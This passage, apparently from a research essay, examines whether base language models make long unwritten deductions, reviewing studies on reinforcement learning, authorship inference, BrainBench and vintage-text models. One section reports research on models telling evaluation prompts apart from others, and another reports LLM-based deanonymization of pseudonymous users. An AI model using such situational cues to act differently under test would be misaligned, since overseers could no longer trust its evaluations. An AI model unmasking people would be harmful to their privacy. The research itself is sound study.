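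With models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the gap between the base model and the trained one while adjusting only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. With models trained by distillation, which means imitating a stronger model's solutions, they closed only 11 per cent. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, whereas distillation teaches it new ones. So few adjustments could hardly contain the answers, which supports their reading. But knowing when to check a result is a large part of the ability to reason.

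Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared several of these explanations on harder problems. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Karan and Du's method brought no consistent improvement there over always choosing the most probable token. A hybrid did far better. Wherever the two models disagreed about the most probable next token, which happened at about 4 per cent of positions, it used the trained model's choice. The table compares this with simpler interventions:

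| What writes the solution | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| As in the second row, using the base model's own first choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Hybrid, using the trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
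| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The trained model almost always began with "Alright", and starting the base model's answers with that word alone recovered about a third of the gain, presumably because it leads into more careful text. The trained model also used "Wait" far more often than the base model did, but inserting it at fixed places made the results worse. "Wait" helped only where there was something to check. In one successful solution, the trained model supplied "Wait" after a total, and the base model then checked for double-counting.

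The base model's 96 per cent share of the tokens doesn't measure its share of the reasoning. The other 4 per cent of a typical hybrid solution is about 250 tokens, and each becomes part of the text the base model continues from. Similarly, a chess player who took a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25 would win many more games while still choosing most of the moves alone.

With 256 attempts, the base and trained models scored almost the same, 61.6 and 61.4 per cent, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The hybrid scored 67.5 per cent, a statistically reliable lead over the trained model, but the difference from the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't claim that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model could never have written.

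Other papers make stronger claims for reinforcement learning. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), it can take a model beyond its base version when the training follows a curriculum. This would fit the finding that small networks needed far less data to learn four-hop questions after they had mastered shorter ones. Zhang and colleagues also cite *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a 2025 paper by Yuan and colleagues, for the claim that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. If that is right, the base model may know the single steps while post-training teaches it some of the ways to chain them. The evidence from Yue, Venhoff and Zhang's groups favours the view that base models can already write many of these chains but choose the right next step too rarely.

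### Where the written steps come from

If a base model copies its steps from solutions it has read, writing them out is no evidence of deduction. Ruis and colleagues tested for such copying by estimating how much each of 5 million pre-training documents had influenced a model's answers. They used influence functions, which estimate from the model's gradients how the probability of an answer would change if a document counted slightly more in training. Removing a document and retraining would give its exact effect, but doing this for millions of documents would take too much compute.

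The study compared 40 factual questions with 40 mathematical ones, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or a linear equation. It used two sizes of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. The answers to the factual questions appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55 per cent of cases for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. The answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared among the most influential documents, even when they were somewhere in the 5 million documents, and the results of the intermediate steps usually didn't either.

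The influential documents for the mathematical questions tended to show how to solve that kind of problem, in formulas or computer code. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others that used different numbers. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from many documents rather than retrieving answers. This is evidence against the idea that models only match stored fragments, at least for simple mathematics. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) also suggests that models learn procedures, since networks learned more from ordinary text, code and mathematics after first training on abstract data without real-world content.

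The study by Ruis and colleagues is only partly about base models. It measured the documents' effects on the base versions, but the answers came from versions trained to follow instructions. Its problems also had only a few steps, each of which the model could do reliably.

### Base models that have read other models' reasoning

Present-day base models learn from text written by both people and other models. The machine-generated datasets that Chan and colleagues mention can include worked solutions from models already trained with reinforcement learning. People also publish such text from their assistants on the web, where developers collect it with everything else.

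This complicates the dispute over reinforcement learning. Training a network to predict a stronger model's solutions is distillation, even if developers do it during pre-training. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. Some of a recent base model's written reasoning may therefore come from the reinforcement learning of an earlier model. When Qwen2.5 writes that there is an error in its calculations and starts again, it could have learned this from mathematicians, other models or both.

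Most of the evidence on reinforcement learning comes from Qwen models of 2024 and 2025, when model-written solutions were already common, so it can't show how much reasoning a network would learn from human text alone. LLaMA 65B is better evidence because it came out in early 2023, before such solutions were common. It could write short proofs in unfamiliar words, though it very likely couldn't solve the AIME.

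### Writing a deduction and predicting ordinary text

None of this shows that a base model makes long deductions when it predicts ordinary text. At the end of Sutskever's detective novel, the model has to predict the culprit's name without writing any notes first. If the detective has already explained the clues, the author has done the reasoning and the model only has to follow it.

A base model writes out reasoning only where reasoning is a likely continuation of the prompt, such as after solved examples or an instruction to work step by step. If the prompt reads like the start of a news story, the model will probably continue the story, and reporters seldom write out the inferences behind each sentence. So a model that could write out a ten-step deduction about the events in the story might still not use one to predict what the reporter writes next.

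Pre-training also pushes a base model to become better at deductions it writes out than at ones it makes silently. When the model predicts the last step of a twenty-step worked solution, the first nineteen are already in the text, so it can lower its loss on the whole solution by learning to make one short inference at a time. That is enough for it to write a long deduction of its own later, without making more than a step or two within a single forward pass.

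## What base models infer about messy real situations

People who credit base models with long unwritten inferences usually cite cases where a model names the author of an unsigned comment, recognises that a language model is writing the text, or picks out the real result of an experiment it has never read about, rather than trivia about Nobel laureates. Although any of these can look like the result of a long deduction, a network can also reach a surprising conclusion by adding up many small pieces of evidence at once. Each case should therefore be judged by how many of the steps depend on one another.

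### Recognising the writer

Users of base models call the ability to infer who wrote a prompt and why "truesight". A researcher who writes as janus described it in *impressions from base gpt 4*, notes on GPT-4-base, which OpenAI opened to only a few people. Given more than a couple of paragraphs of careful writing, the model usually inferred a lot about janus correctly. It also made regular mistakes, such as dating the text to 2020 or 2021. When it had less text, it took janus for a more typical member of the field, with more formal education and more conventional reasons for being interested in language models. Those errors basically disappeared once janus had written enough.

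A system would behave this way if it started from what is typical and adjusted its guess with each piece of evidence. A system that relied on a chain of deductions would be more likely to fail abruptly when a step was missing.

Janus also made the more ambitious claim that GPT-4-base, given a description of GPT models and an imitation of janus's voice, worked out the core ideas of *Simulators*, an essay on the view that language models are simulators. But janus was choosing among four continuations of 100 tokens each. Each choice can add at most two bits of information about what janus wanted, so fifty choices could add as many as 100 bits. Janus admits to choosing mostly for a preferred direction, and was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to publish the outputs, so readers could not judge how much of the insight came from the model.

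A small measurement by janus is easier to assess. The prompt was the text of a forum comment followed by "comment by", and janus read off the probability of the first token of the author's name. One comment was by gwern, a prolific pseudonymous writer, and the other by the AI researcher Beth Barnes. Both models are base models from OpenAI with the same training cutoff, and davinci-002 is the weaker one:

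| Author of the comment | davinci-002 | GPT-4-base | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| gwern | 1.3% | 84.6% | 66 times |
| Beth Barnes | 0.01% | 5.9% | 576 times |

Barnes's comment shows the larger increase but is the less impressive result. GPT-4-base gave Barnes a probability of about 6 per cent, behind three other names, so it would usually have named somebody else. The model did succeed with gwern's comment, giving him about 92 per cent when the capitalised spelling is counted. However, gwern writes a great deal on these subjects, and the model gave him 2.4 per cent even for Barnes's comment.

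GPT-4-base still drew some evidence from the wording of Barnes's comment. It gave her a probability of only 0.005 per cent for gwern's comment, and about 1,100 times that for her own. This ratio exaggerates the evidence, because gwern took most of the probability for his own comment. If we exclude him from both comparisons, the ratio is roughly 90.

### How weak cues add up

A worked example shows how far such evidence can go without any chain of deductions. Suppose that any of 10,000 people could equally well have written an unsigned comment. The comment has ten distinctive features, such as a favourite technical term, a spelling, a way of hedging and a fondness for brackets. Each feature is three times as likely in a comment by one particular person as in a comment by anyone else. If the features are independent, Bayes' theorem gives the odds that this person wrote it:

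(1 / 9,999) × 3¹⁰ = 59,049 / 9,999 ≈ 5.9.

Odds of 5.9 to 1 are a probability of about 86 per cent. Any one of these features alone would have raised the probability only from 0.01 per cent to 0.03 per cent.

A network is well suited to this calculation. It gives each possible next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding ln 3, or about 1.1, to a name's score triples its odds, so ten features that each triple the odds add about 11. None of the features depends on another, so the network can detect all ten in the same layers and then add up their contributions, and a hundred features would need no more sequential steps than ten.

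Ten pieces of evidence that each favour one answer by three to one can identify one person in 10,000 when they all bear directly on the answer, but they give a poor result when each one only supports the next. Evidence of that strength makes an evenly balanced question 75 per cent certain, so if the steps in a chain of ten are independent, all ten are correct only 5.6 per cent of the time.

The calculation assumes that the ten features are independent. If they carried only as much information as five independent ones, the probability would be 2.4 per cent instead of 86. Writing habits overlap, so a model needs more or stronger cues than the example suggests, but it doesn't need a longer chain of deductions.

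### Larger studies of authorship

Researchers have studied what models can infer about writers since at least 2023, when Staab and colleagues published *Beyond Memorization*, on violating privacy through inference. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, built a method that relies openly on adding up small cues. It works as follows:

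1. A post-trained model rewrites every text in a neutral style.
2. A second model receives one text by a candidate author in both versions, neutral and original, as an example. It also receives the neutral version of the disputed text.
3. The program averages the log-probabilities that the second model gives to the actual tokens of the disputed text. The candidate whose examples lead to the highest average is the predicted author.

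The second model only has to predict the disputed text, without naming anyone, and it does this slightly better after an example in the right style. If the right example makes each token 1 per cent more probable, it makes a 700-token text about 1,060 times more probable.

On three collections of fiction, larger models identified the author more often, though not on a collection of company emails:

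| Scoring model | Fiction, 2012 set | Fiction, 2018 set | Fiction, 2019 set | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 1 billion weights | 33% | 46% | 70% | 24% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 44% | 52% | 72% | 23% |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 61% | 63% | 84% | 24% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 71% | 70% | 89% | 21% |

Miralles-González and colleagues call the scoring models "foundational", in contrast to the instruction-tuned model that rewrites the texts, which suggests but doesn't confirm that the scoring models are base models. They think the emails may be too noisy for a larger model to help. They also warn that topics can reveal who wrote a text, which makes it hard to attribute the results to style alone. Their method should reduce this problem, since the scoring model already has the text's content from the neutral version.

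The rise with model size fits janus's comparison of davinci-002 with GPT-4-base. It is evidence that larger models know more about how people write, but not that they make longer inferences. The method only adds up token probabilities, and a better grasp of style directly improves each one.

Other results support this. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes an earlier method that used pretrained models such as Llama3-70B to choose among ten authors of film reviews and blogs. The method was right about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. In 2026, writers also reported that Claude Opus 4.7, a post-trained model, could identify them. The *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* lists several of these reports, but people are more likely to write about being recognised than about a failed guess.

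Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. In one experiment, they split Reddit users' histories into earlier and later profiles and used their method to match the profiles that belonged to the same person. In the best result across their datasets, the method found 68 per cent of the true matches, and 90 per cent of the matches it proposed were correct (68 per cent recall at 90 per cent precision). The best method without a language model found almost none of the true matches at that precision.

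An agent with full internet access also identified pseudonymous Hacker News users from their profiles and conversations. This could involve several linked deductions. For example, a detail in one post might suggest an employer, and the employer's website might suggest a name. But such an agent can search, read what it finds and search again. Its success is therefore evidence that an agent can carry out long investigations with written intermediate results, but it provides little evidence about what a base model infers in a forward pass.

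### Recognising its own situation

To recognise its own situation, a model might have to infer the purpose of the text from features of the prompt, and then infer what it should write. The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests parts of this ability. Evans, who worked on the dataset, said in the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that it has about 17 tasks and 12,000 questions, and that the team tested 19 models on it. Base models generally did much worse than post-trained ones.

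The gap is hard to interpret as a difference in reasoning. Some questions are about facts such as the model's release date or design, which developers can teach an assistant in post-training. A base model also won't necessarily answer as itself. On the web, the reply to "When were you released?" could come from a former prisoner or a character in a story. If the base model continues the text as one of them, it scores zero regardless of what it could have inferred about language models.

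Even the harder tasks require few steps in sequence. In one, the prompt gives AIs and humans different instructions, such as answering in German or in English. The model has to combine the fact that it is an AI with the instruction for AIs, which is a single inference. Evans found this task surprisingly difficult for many models. Another task asks models to tell apart prompts from pre-training, fine-tuning and evaluation. The format of a prompt could be enough for that, since web pages and exam questions look different.

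In the most open-ended task, the model writes a long answer describing itself and its situation. Claude 3 Opus, which is post-trained, guessed that it might be part of a study of self-awareness in language models, although the question didn't mention one. GPT-4-base also had some success, which surprised Evans more. The guess about a study is impressive, but a person could make it in one step, because researchers ask such questions and ordinary users rarely do. The long format also lets a model write down one observation and use it in the next sentence.

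Another experiment tested behaviour instead of self-description. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on the description of a test, without any examples, and the models then passed the test. To do this, the models had to recall the description and act on it, which is a useful but short inference.

Janus's notes describe a stranger case, in which texts that janus built up by choosing among GPT-4-base's continuations usually began to describe themselves, and even the software janus was using. Sometimes the model generated complaints about the gibberish in a text and then ended it. A fairly simple explanation is that the texts by then were mostly machine-written, and their faults made a machine author more likely. Once one continuation had mentioned this, every later forward pass could build on the remark. Janus didn't set out to produce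 such texts, but preferred interesting and consistent continuations and thought that those preferences often favoured them.

### What a detective story would have to test

Sutskever's detective novel is the clearest example of a text that seems to need a long inference that isn't written out. He offered it as an illustration, not a measurement. Many mysteries can be solved without a chain of deductions, so a model's correct answer would support his argument only if the story required one.

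Suppose five of the six suspects in a mystery novel have solid alibis, each in a different chapter. A reader can rule out each of the five separately, leaving the sixth. A network could do the same by using the alibis as parallel cues, each lowering one name's score. Motive, opportunity and suspicious behaviour can likewise raise a name's score.

Now suppose the doctor has an alibi for nine o'clock, the time shown on the stopped clock in the victim's study. A servant mentions that the clock was still running at ten, although it had shown the wrong time all week. The stopped clock therefore doesn't give the true time of death, so the alibi may cover the wrong hour, and the doctor could have been in the study. Each conclusion is a premise for the next. If the author makes the doctor look innocent in every other respect, adding up impressions would lead to the wrong suspect.

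Famous mystery novels are poor tests because reviews and summaries name the culprit. Changing the characters' names doesn't help much if the plot remains recognisable. A fair test needs stories written after the model's training data was collected, with two versions of each. For example, a servant could mention that a clock is faulty in one version, as a clue to whether the doctor is guilty, while the clock keeps perfect time in the other. If the model gives the doctor the same probability of being the culprit in both versions, it isn't using the clue. A third version without any of the clues would show how often the model can guess the culprit from genre conventions.

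The experimenter should also give the stories to a base model and measure the probability of each name before the detective explains anything, so that the model can't use written reasoning to find the answer. LLaMA 65B had trouble with proof by cases even in writing, which is a reason to expect difficulty with stories that require supposing each suspect guilty in turn, but not with stories that only require working through a list of alibis.

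### Predicting the results of experiments

The best evidence that base models can predict something unknown about the world comes from BrainBench, a test described in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). For each of 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023, a neuroscientist wrote a second version that kept the background and methods but changed the result, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. The task is to pick the real version.

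The researchers calculated the perplexity of each version (e raised to the power of the average loss per token) and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, so the models didn't have to answer any questions. This method suits base models well because it uses the same probabilities that pre-training adjusts.

The models averaged 81.4 per cent and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Experts who rated their knowledge of an abstract's topic highly reached 66.2 per cent. Base models did better than versions of the same models trained for conversation, so this result applies directly to base models. Models were right more often when the difference in perplexity was large.

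Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the scores. The abstracts showed none of the statistical signs of a memorised text, unlike the Gettysburg Address. Models did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have circulated before publication. Luo and colleagues also trained a small network only on neuroscience papers, without preprints or the test abstracts, and it too beat the experts.

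The models used information about the particular study and did not rely only on the altered sentences. Their accuracy fell sharply when the researchers showed them those sentences without the rest of the abstract. It also fell when the researchers replaced the surrounding sentences with others from the same subfield.

That information might include hints about the result as well as the method, because people write the opening of an abstract when they already know what the study found. If the opening stresses that little is known about how a brain region suppresses fear, a finding about suppression is likely to follow. Guessing the result from such a hint would count as using the whole abstract, but it is not the same as working out what the experiment should find. The neuroscientists could see the same openings, so the hints don't make the comparison unfair, though a language model may be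 better at detecting them.

The scoring also counts an item as correct even if the model only slightly favours the right option. When the correct answer is "decreases", a model that gives it a probability of 0.31 and "increases" 0.29 gets the item right, if the rest of the text makes no difference. An accuracy of 81 per cent therefore means that the models usually give the correct result the higher probability, not that they could state it with confidence before seeing the two options.

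Luo and colleagues doubt that the models deduce anything. They suspect that predicting neuroscience results depends on "many noisy intertwined signals" from different subfields, in which case writing out a chain of reasoning wouldn't help. If they are right, BrainBench resembles the example of the unsigned comment, in that hundreds of earlier papers each make one result slightly more plausible and the model adds up their influence.

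A follow-up by Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, supports this reading. They trained some GPT-2 networks from scratch on two decades of neuroscience papers, 1.3 billion tokens in all, and others on the same papers with every character in reverse order. The smallest networks, with 124 million weights, matched the experts, and the largest, with 774 million, surpassed them. The networks trained on reversed text did at least as well as the others.

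A network that reads backwards processes an abstract's conclusion before its methods, so it must be estimating how well the methods fit the result rather than predicting the result from the experiment's design. Learned associations between methods and results would easily explain this, since they work in both directions. The finding doesn't rule out deduction, because an ideal predictor would give a text the same total probability in either order.

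Karmim and colleagues also trained networks with 124 million weights, and those scored 0.01 when they had to combine two facts about people who had never appeared in connecting text. The training data and tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but since other networks of this size can equal neuroscientists on BrainBench, success there probably doesn't depend on long chains of deductions.

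### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

A model can even predict a physical system almost perfectly without inferring the law behind it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with planets. Kepler described their orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that grows with the masses of the two bodies and shrinks with the square of the distance between them. The researchers tested whether a network trained to predict positions would also infer this force law.

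A transformer with 109 million weights trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of coordinates. It learned to predict the next position from the ones before, and its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

The researchers tested what the network had learned with what they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when it has little data. A physicist who sees a few measurements from an orbit would extend them using masses, distances and velocities. If the network has learned to represent orbits in those terms, it should extend a small dataset in a similar way.

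The probe is easiest to follow in a simpler experiment, in which a marker moves left or right along a line with five positions. The researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tuned the network on 100 move sequences, each with the label of its final position, and looked at its answers for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 different sets of labels. Let m(x) be the network's answer for sequence x, and s(x) the position where x ends. The probe estimates two quantities:

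R = P(m(x) = m(y) | s(x) = s(y)),

D = 1 − P(m(x) = m(y) | s(x) ≠ s(y)).

R is high if the transformer treats sequences alike when they end in the same place, and D is high if it distinguishes sequences that end in different places. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 for R and 0.68 for D. Yet every next move it predicted in its original task was legal.

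For planets, the researchers replaced the labels with quantities calculated from the planets' true positions, velocities and masses, and compared the network with a program that had access to those values. The network often gave similar answers for very different physical states, and different answers for similar states.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The same search on predictions from a program that had the true values found Newton's law in all five samples of solar systems. For the transformer, it found a different formula each time, and none made physical sense. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so it didn't depend on distance.

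The network predicted the effects extremely well but did not infer their hidden cause, even with 20 billion tokens of training data. This is a counterexample to the idea that sufficiently good prediction must bring an understanding of what produced the data. The result is also consistent with how the network was trained. An ellipse predicts the next position as well as the law of gravitation does, so learning the law would not lower the training loss.

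The same thing happened in the board game Othello. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network trained on game records to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right. It had kept the distinctions that affect the next token and blurred others. However, it had learned a good deal about the board, so it would be too harsh to say it had no world model. After fine-tuning, it could tell which player had more pieces 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for a network without the earlier training.

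The researchers also gave a small test to three post-trained reasoning models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, gave an unexplained "outcome" for ten of them, and asked for the rest. The outcomes were the strength of the gravitational force. In the paper's example, the outcome at (−26.06, −7.01) is 0.0000291. The squared distance from the sun there is about 728, and multiplying the two gives a constant of about 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 657, and dividing the constant by it gives an outcome of about 0.0000323.

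This takes a few dependent steps: guessing that the outcome is a force, calculating the squared distance, finding the constant and applying it elsewhere. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, and they could write out reasoning of any length, but most of their predictions were poor. The test used only five solar systems per model, which is too few to estimate how often newer models would fail. But it shows that a model can fail to recognise a situation where a law applies, even when the law is in its training data and the model can write out its reasoning.

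The small transformer may have failed for more specific reasons. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the original design made it hard for the network to learn even the positions of objects. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, and at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. After training, a linear readout of the token representations explained only 86 per cent of the variation in true position. Without accurate distances, the network would be unlikely to discover a law that depends on them.

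Liu and colleagues fixed this by giving the network continuous coordinates, and added noise to the training sequences so that small errors wouldn't build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get Newton's solution they also had to restrict it to the most recent positions. A network that sees a long stretch of an orbit can fit a curve through it and extend the curve. With only the last two positions, it has too little of the orbit to do that. For a short time interval Δt, the next position is approximately

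rₙ₊₁ ≈ 2rₙ − rₙ₋₁ − (Δt)² GM rₙ / |rₙ|³,

where r is the planet's position relative to the sun, G is the gravitational constant and M is the sun's mass. The last term is the effect of gravity, so a network that sees only two positions has to calculate something equivalent to the force. Under that restriction, the researchers found representations of the force inside the network.

So a network trained to predict the next token in orbit data can learn the law after a modest change of design. But the change worked by removing an easier way to predict the orbits. A base language model still has its long context and all the associations in its training text, and both give it more ways to predict what people write without working out the causes behind it.

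## Tests that would separate long deduction from recall and correlation

A right answer does not show how a model reached it. Experimenters can learn more by changing something a deduction would depend on and seeing whether the answer changes too. They can keep the conclusion out of the training text, change a premise, lengthen the chain of deductions, or alter an intermediate result inside the network. In each case, the expected outcome depends on whether the model uses long deduction, short inference or association, but each test leaves some other explanation open.

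### Models that have read nothing after a certain date

A model can't have read a conclusion if it was trained only on text from before anyone had reached it. *Vintage Large Language Models*, a talk about such models, suggests training one on text up to 1989 and seeing whether it can reinvent the web or blockchains. Telling a modern model to pretend it is living in the past is not enough. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that prompting did not produce convincing period text, and that only training on old text guarantees the absence of later ideas.

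In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest such model they know of. Its base version has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They also mention that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They report no results for these tests. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* documents a smaller model that its developer trained on physics texts from before 1900, as a step towards a final stage of reinforcement learning called "discovery RL". Anything the finished model discovers will therefore be evidence about a post-trained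 model rather than a base model.

What researchers have measured is how much later events surprise these models. They divide the model's total loss on a description of an event by its length:

surprise in bits per byte = loss in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

Levine and colleagues calculated talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 events. It increased for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to test several such models, including their own TypewriterLM, whose training text stops in 1913. Surprise was higher for events after the models' cut-off dates, but stayed fairly flat for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model whose training text covers all but the end of the period.

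All the views predict that a model's surprise will increase after its cut-off date, so measuring surprise does not separate them. Even a model that could foresee some events from their causes would not know the new names and words. The increase may also have a cause other than the cut-off date. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model, reports an increase across later years even in a network whose training text included the history used for the test.

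If a model did reach a later discovery, researchers would first need to check whether the discovery had leaked into its training text. Information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany leaked into Talkie's, even though its developers filtered out documents with signs of a later date. Old books may have modern introductions or be misdated. *Vintage Large Language Models* adds that some leakage is unavoidable because what people preserve depends on what they care about. An archive of physics from before 1911 might therefore contain an unusual amount of work that later turned out to matter.

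A failure would be hard to interpret too, because these models are weak. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues compared base models on school science questions, most of which have four options, so guessing gives about 25 per cent:

| Base model | Text up to | Weights | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
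| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of the questions presuppose later knowledge. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design, on web text and found that leaving out such questions roughly halved the gap between the two models. Poor scans also make training less effective. But a model that barely beats guessing on school science would almost certainly fail to discover general relativity, whether or not base models can make long deductions.

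The closest existing result comes from a programming test. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few programs in Python, a language invented about sixty years later, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. Every correct solution was a single line or a small change to an example. In one, talkie received a function that shifts every letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the inverse by changing a plus sign to a minus. No training document could have stated this solution, but it takes only about one inference from the function in the prompt.

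General relativity is a poor target for separating the views. Einstein worked on it for years and wrote a lot along the way, so both sides should expect a model to fail if it has to answer immediately. A minor finding that follows from earlier publications in two or three steps would be more informative. *Vintage Large Language Models* suggests giving a model hints and seeing whether it can fill in the blanks. If each hint supplies one intermediate conclusion, the number of hints a model needs shows how much of the chain it can complete by itself.

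Experimenters also have to count the wrong discoveries. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas and DNA changes, and counted exact matches with results published after the models' cut-off dates. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in this extra training appeared only once. The paper explains this by assuming that some statements a model hasn't seen are plausible but unsettled, each with a probability between α and β of being true. The expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods among the model's proposals of this kind then lies between

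α / (1 − α) and β / (1 − β).

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the model produces between one and nine falsehoods for every discovery. A model could therefore make real discoveries by guessing at statements that resemble known facts. Its discoveries would be evidence of deduction only if it assigned a higher probability to the true conclusions than to equally plausible false ones.

### Removing a topic removes its premises

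Developers can also filter one subject out of a modern collection of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons to make models safer. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, 8.42 per cent of the pre-training documents. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models had no formal instruction-tuning, though the final stage of training included some instructional text.

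The filtered models did no better than chance at picking the right answer to specialist biology questions when the experimenters scored each answer separately. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. Even after further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, they did worse on the topic than models with other safeguards.

This is weak evidence that base models can't work out what developers leave out, because the filter removed whole documents, and with them many of the premises from which a model could have inferred the missing facts. Many of the questions also ask about experimental findings, such as which of several viruses carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, and even a perfect reasoner would need data to answer those. The filtered models could understand text about the subject but lacked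 the facts, since they did well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt.

If the filter often removes premises, a wrong answer can be almost no evidence that a model can't combine them. Suppose that a conclusion depends on three premises, and that a model that can combine them answers correctly 60 per cent of the time, while one that can't is right 5 per cent of the time by guessing. If all three premises are still in the training text, a wrong answer favours the view that the model can't combine them by 0.95 to 0.40, or about 2.4 to 1. If the filter instead removes each premise independently half the time, all three survive in only one case in eight. In the other cases even the capable model has to guess, so it is right only about 12 per cent of the time overall, and a wrong answer favours the same view by just 1.08 to 1.

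Researchers can also try to remove knowledge after training (unlearning). Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, applied this to well-known algorithms, then asked the models to reinvent them. The models failed on nearly half, and the algorithms they recovered tended to be simple. Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on the ability to reinvent, because some knowledge of the algorithm may have survived. The bound holds only if unlearning left the premises intact, and it could easily have damaged ideas closely related to the algorithm. An algorithm also takes many tokens to write out, so this test provides little evidence about inference without written steps.

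A better filter would remove only the documents that state the conclusion or combine its premises, and keep every document that states a single premise. The developers would also train a second, otherwise identical model on the unfiltered text. If both models recall the premises but only the second gives the conclusion, the filtered model has failed to deduce it. If both give the conclusion, the filtered model has either deduced it or used a shortcut that the filter missed. *Vintage Large Language Models* describes a way to get such a pair that takes less compute, by training one model on text up to a certain date and then training two copies of it further on different text.

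### Searching the training text

When developers publish all their training text, researchers can look for conclusions that happen to be missing from it instead of removing one themselves. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) notes that the developers of OLMo3 and Apertus release their data along with snapshots of the networks. For the question about Taylor Swift and Iria Flavia, a researcher would list every name and spelling for both, then search for documents that contain a name for each. What's In My Big Data, the tool Yang and colleagues used to check older questions, counts such documents in public collections.

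The same search can show whether the premises are present, how often they appear and whether two of them share a document. That makes a failure much more informative than it is after filtering. If a fact appears thousands of times and the model recalls it, missing knowledge can't explain why the model doesn't use it.

Searching for names is a strict test for questions about people and places, since any document that states the conclusion has to refer to both. It works less well for a conclusion such as that a company hid a leak from its customers, which writers can express in many ways, some without naming the company. The search also has to cover the text the model trained on. Yang and colleagues could not rule out that some of the models they tested had trained on sentences generated automatically from a database of facts, which could have stated the combined facts outright. Even a complete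 search shows only that the training text doesn't state the conclusion. The model could still have combined the premises during training, before anyone asked the question.

### Changing a premise

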